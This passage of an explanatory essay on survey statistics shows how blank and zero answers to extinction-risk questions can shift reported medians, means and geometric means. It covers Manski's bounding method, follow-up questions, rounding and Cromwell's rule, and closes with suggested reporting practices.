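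Rubin showed that Bayesian and likelihood methods can ignore the cause of the blanks if answers are missing at random and the process that produces the blanks has separate parameters. Methods based on repeated sampling, such as ordinary confidence intervals, also require that the blanks be unrelated to the answers people did give. These are the weakest general conditions that guarantee a correct result. A plain median of the completed answers doesn't adjust for who gave them, so it has that guarantee only if answers are missing completely at random. Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that some people left a blank because their answer was zero, which would violate that condition.

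The completed forms can't show which explanation is right. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) calls assumptions about missing answers untestable, because only the missing answers could contradict them.

### How far blanks can move a median

In another invented survey, 15 people return a form and ten of them give a probability of extinction:

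0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%

The median of these ten answers is 1.5%. If the five blanks meant zero, there are 15 answers, and the median is the eighth from the bottom, 0.1%. If the five people would all have given very high answers, the median is 5%. The result can therefore be one-fifteenth of the published median or more than three times as high.

Fewer blanks do less damage, and more do a great deal:

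| Blanks added to the ten answers | Share of forms blank | Median if all blanks mean zero | Median if all blanks mean 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 9 | 47% | 0.01% | 20% |

There is a simple rule behind the third column. Let *b* be the share of people who left a blank and meant zero, with *b* below one half. Half of all the people lie below the true median. The blanks already supply *b* of that half, so only 0.5 − *b* has to come from the people who wrote a number, who make up 1 − *b* of the total. The true median is therefore the value that a share

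(0.5 − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the written answers fall below. With a third of the forms blank, this is a quarter, so the analyst should read off the point a quarter of the way up the written answers instead of the halfway point. If half or more of the people meant zero, the median is zero or close to it. When the blanks stand for very high answers, the share is 0.5 / (1 − *b*), or three quarters in this case.

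The rule can't be applied to the Oxford survey because its report doesn't give the number of people who left each box empty. Counting the dots in the appendix would give a rough minimum at best, because some dots may overlap and anyone who skipped every question left no dots.

The mean of the ten written answers is about 4.4%. Adding five zeros lowers it only to 2.9%, while adding five answers of 100% raises it to 36%. Someone who worries mainly about hidden zeros might therefore trust the mean more than the median, but a few careless high answers can make the mean far too high.

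### Reporting a range

The economist Charles Manski built a general method from this kind of calculation. The analyst fills in the missing answers with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and reports both results. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows that this gives the lowest and highest possible values of a median, or of any other point in the ranking. For the share of people who hold some view, the range runs from

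*P*(view | answered) × *P*(answered)

to the same figure plus *P*(blank). In the survey of AI researchers and biologists, the share who put the risk at 1% or more is between 45% and 70%. The range is 25 points wide because 25% of the people left a blank.

Horowitz and Manski tried this on a survey of young Americans. Of the 6,812 people in the random sample, 5,556 reported whether they were working in 1991, and 78% of those had a job. If none of the other 1,256 had a job, the employment rate for the whole sample was 64%, and if they all did, it was 82%. Sampling error could have moved each bound by only about a percentage point. The survey's standard correction for missing people gave 79.6%, which could be right only if about 87% of them had jobs. Earlier research had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be working than those who stayed.

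Asking more people doesn't narrow the range, because some of the new people leave blanks too. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (2024), Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters should report the middle of the range when they know nothing about the missing answers. For the AI survey, that would be 57.5%, which can be wrong by at most 12.5 points, whereas the 60% from the people who answered could be wrong by 15. The middle is less obvious when the range is of possible medians for tiny probabilities, because halfway between 0.1% and 5% is 2.55% on an ordinary scale but about 0.7% on a logarithmic one.

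Published confidence intervals do not account for the uncertainty that blanks and zeros add. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its 2022 tournament noted that the upper end of the interval for the superforecasters' median extinction estimate was only about twice the lower end. Another replied that such an interval depends only on how tightly the answers cluster around the middle, and that forecasters' rounding makes them cluster. In the invented survey with five blanks, the upper end of the range is 50 times the lower end, even before allowing for chance.

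An obvious objection to Manski's method is that its ranges are often too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 New York Times poll in which about 1.4% of the voters whom pollsters called took part. Without further assumptions, a candidate's support could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. The range is much narrower for a conference organiser who collects 60 forms with four blanks on each question.

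### Narrowing the range

Other answers on the Oxford form can narrow the range without further questions, because coherent answers to one question limit the possible answers to another. If each of the five people who left extinction blank in the invented survey had written 2% for a billion deaths from the same cause, their missing answers would lie between 0 and 2%. The median would then lie between 0.1% and 2%, instead of 0.1% and 5%. Similarly, a person's highest estimate for extinction from any single cause sets a minimum for their estimate of extinction from all causes combined.

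This assumes that the respondents were coherent, and some probably weren't. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An analyst can publish the wide range first, then the narrower one with the assumption that produced it.

Follow-up questions can also recover some information from people who leave a blank. In 1996, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, found that 12.4% of the people who said they had earnings did not give the amount. The interviewers then asked them whether it was more than $25,000, and 73% answered. Most of these also answered a second question, which used a threshold of $50,000 or $5,000. A survey of catastrophic risks could ask people who leave a blank whether the chance is above 1 in 1,000, then ask about a higher or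 lower figure.

When people who left a blank are asked whether their estimate is below a given figure, that figure can act as an anchor. Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that each person is at least as likely to answer correctly as not. The number of people whose estimate is below the figure is then at most twice the number who say so. If 20 people left a blank and six of them now say "below 1 in 1,000", as many as 12 might be below it, and at least eight are at or above it. This range is less precise than the six answers taken at face value, but more informative than the blanks.

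### What a zero can mean

An answer of zero can mean that the respondent thinks the event is impossible, that they rounded down from a figure such as 0.2%, or that they think the chance is too small to matter. A respondent who means the last of these may still agree, if asked, that the event could happen.

*Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011) separated some of these meanings by asking people about swine flu. Participants marked their chance of catching it, and of dying if they did, on a line from 0 to 100%. Those who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with more choices inside that range. Fewer people then said zero, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and what they said they did about the disease. This improvement suggests that people weren't just picking a small number because the form now included some.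 The study concerned personal risks, so it can't show how many zeros for human extinction would change.

A respondent's other answers also give clues about how coarsely they round. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, used this idea on the Health and Retirement Study, replacing each stated probability with a range. A simplified version for zeros looks like this:

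| The person's other answers | A zero could mean anything up to |
|---|---|
| Only 0, 50 and 100% | 25% |
| Multiples of 10% | 5% |
| Multiples of 5% | 2.5% |
| Whole percentages, such as 3% | 0.5% |

The true ranges are often narrower. Giustinelli and colleagues found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Someone who says 40% and 70% may still distinguish 1% from 2%. The Oxford form has 25 questions, so the original answers might be enough to classify most respondents this way.

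Respondents can also give a number without having an opinion. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman suspected that people who say 50% often mean they don't know. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether each figure was a good estimate or the respondent did not know the chances. A survey could be wrong to count every 50% as an opinion, or to count every blank as the lack of one.

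How much these habits matter depends on the question. Kleinjans and van Soest, in *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, modelled rounding, 50% answers and blanks together for six questions from the Health and Retirement Study. Allowing for them made little difference to the estimated distribution of what people really believed. But an error of two or three percentage points, which hardly matters for the chance of still having a job at 62, is larger than the entire difference between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

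### Cromwell's rule

Many statisticians think nobody should give a probability of exactly zero to anything that could conceivably happen. Dennis Lindley named this principle *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

The argument comes from the way evidence changes probabilities. In Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they gave an event beforehand by the strength of the new evidence:

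new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | event) / *P*(evidence | no event)

Suppose someone starts with odds of one to a billion that a technology will kill everyone, then sees three independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times more likely if the danger is real. Their odds become even, a probability of 50%. Someone who started at zero would stay there however much evidence they saw, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. People who write zero on a questionnaire sometimes change their minds, which suggests that they did not mean exactly zero.

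However, the rule does not cover contradictions, such as humanity dying out in 2090 and holding an election in 2095. It also can't apply to every exact value of a continuous quantity. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability of hitting any one exact point is zero, yet the dart hits some point. A respondent who thinks "superintelligent AI" has no clear meaning doesn't have to put any number on it, and leaving the answer blank is more honest than entering zero.

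For surveys, the most important limit of Cromwell's rule is that it sets no minimum above zero. A probability of one in a million satisfies it, and so does one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who writes 1% only because zero would seem arrogant follows the rule but may still overstate the risk enormously.

### What zeros do to averages

If nine people put a risk at 1% and a tenth person puts it at zero, the median is 1% and the ordinary mean is 0.9%. The geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the answers together, so the single zero makes it zero regardless of the other nine answers.

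Analysts sometimes avoid this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but then the choice of number decides the result:

| The zero becomes | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 1% | 0.90% | 0.40% |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 1% | 0.90% | 0.20% |
| 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | 1% | 0.90% | 0.10% |

The analyst, not the respondent, chose whether to replace the zero with one in a million or one in a trillion, and that choice changed the published figure by a factor of four. A single zero matters less in a larger group, because the effect depends on the share of answers that are zero. If 30% of the answers are zeros, making the replacement a thousand times smaller divides the geometric mean by about eight, whether there are ten people or ten thousand.

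Leaving the zeros out brings the geometric mean back to 1%, but it excludes the most sceptical person, as the Oxford survey may have done with blanks. It is clearer to report both that 10% of respondents said zero and that the geometric mean of the others was 1%. Using the median avoids having to choose a number to replace the zeros, but the result still depends on whether the analyst counts them.

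### What to record

Later surveys have not made this much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the tournament's medians without an explanation of how the institute treated blanks or zeros, so anyone who wants to know has to search a 754-page report. AI Impacts checked who skipped questions in its 2023 survey, but that can't show what their answers would have been. The online survey with 33 ready-made answers let people say that an AI catastrophe was certain but not that it was impossible.

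A better form would add a few boxes beside the space for a number, which could be labelled "below 1 in a million", "impossible", "no opinion" and "I don't think a number makes sense here". For each question, the organisers should publish how many people ticked each box and how many left everything blank. They should also give the median with the blanks left out, with them counted as zeros, and with them counted as very high answers.

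A "below 1 in a million" box could anchor respondents' estimates, so organisers should vary the threshold between respondents. A "no opinion" box lets people skip the question when a minute's thought would have produced a reasonable estimate, and the median then describes only people who are willing to give an opinion.

Still, the boxes can remove much uncertainty. If, of the five people who gave no number in the invented survey, two tick "below 1 in a million", two tick "no opinion", and one ticks nothing, then the first two count as very low answers, the next two are excluded, and only the last remains unexplained. The median among people with an opinion now lies between 0.5% and 1%, compared with 0.1% to 5% when all five blanks were unexplained.
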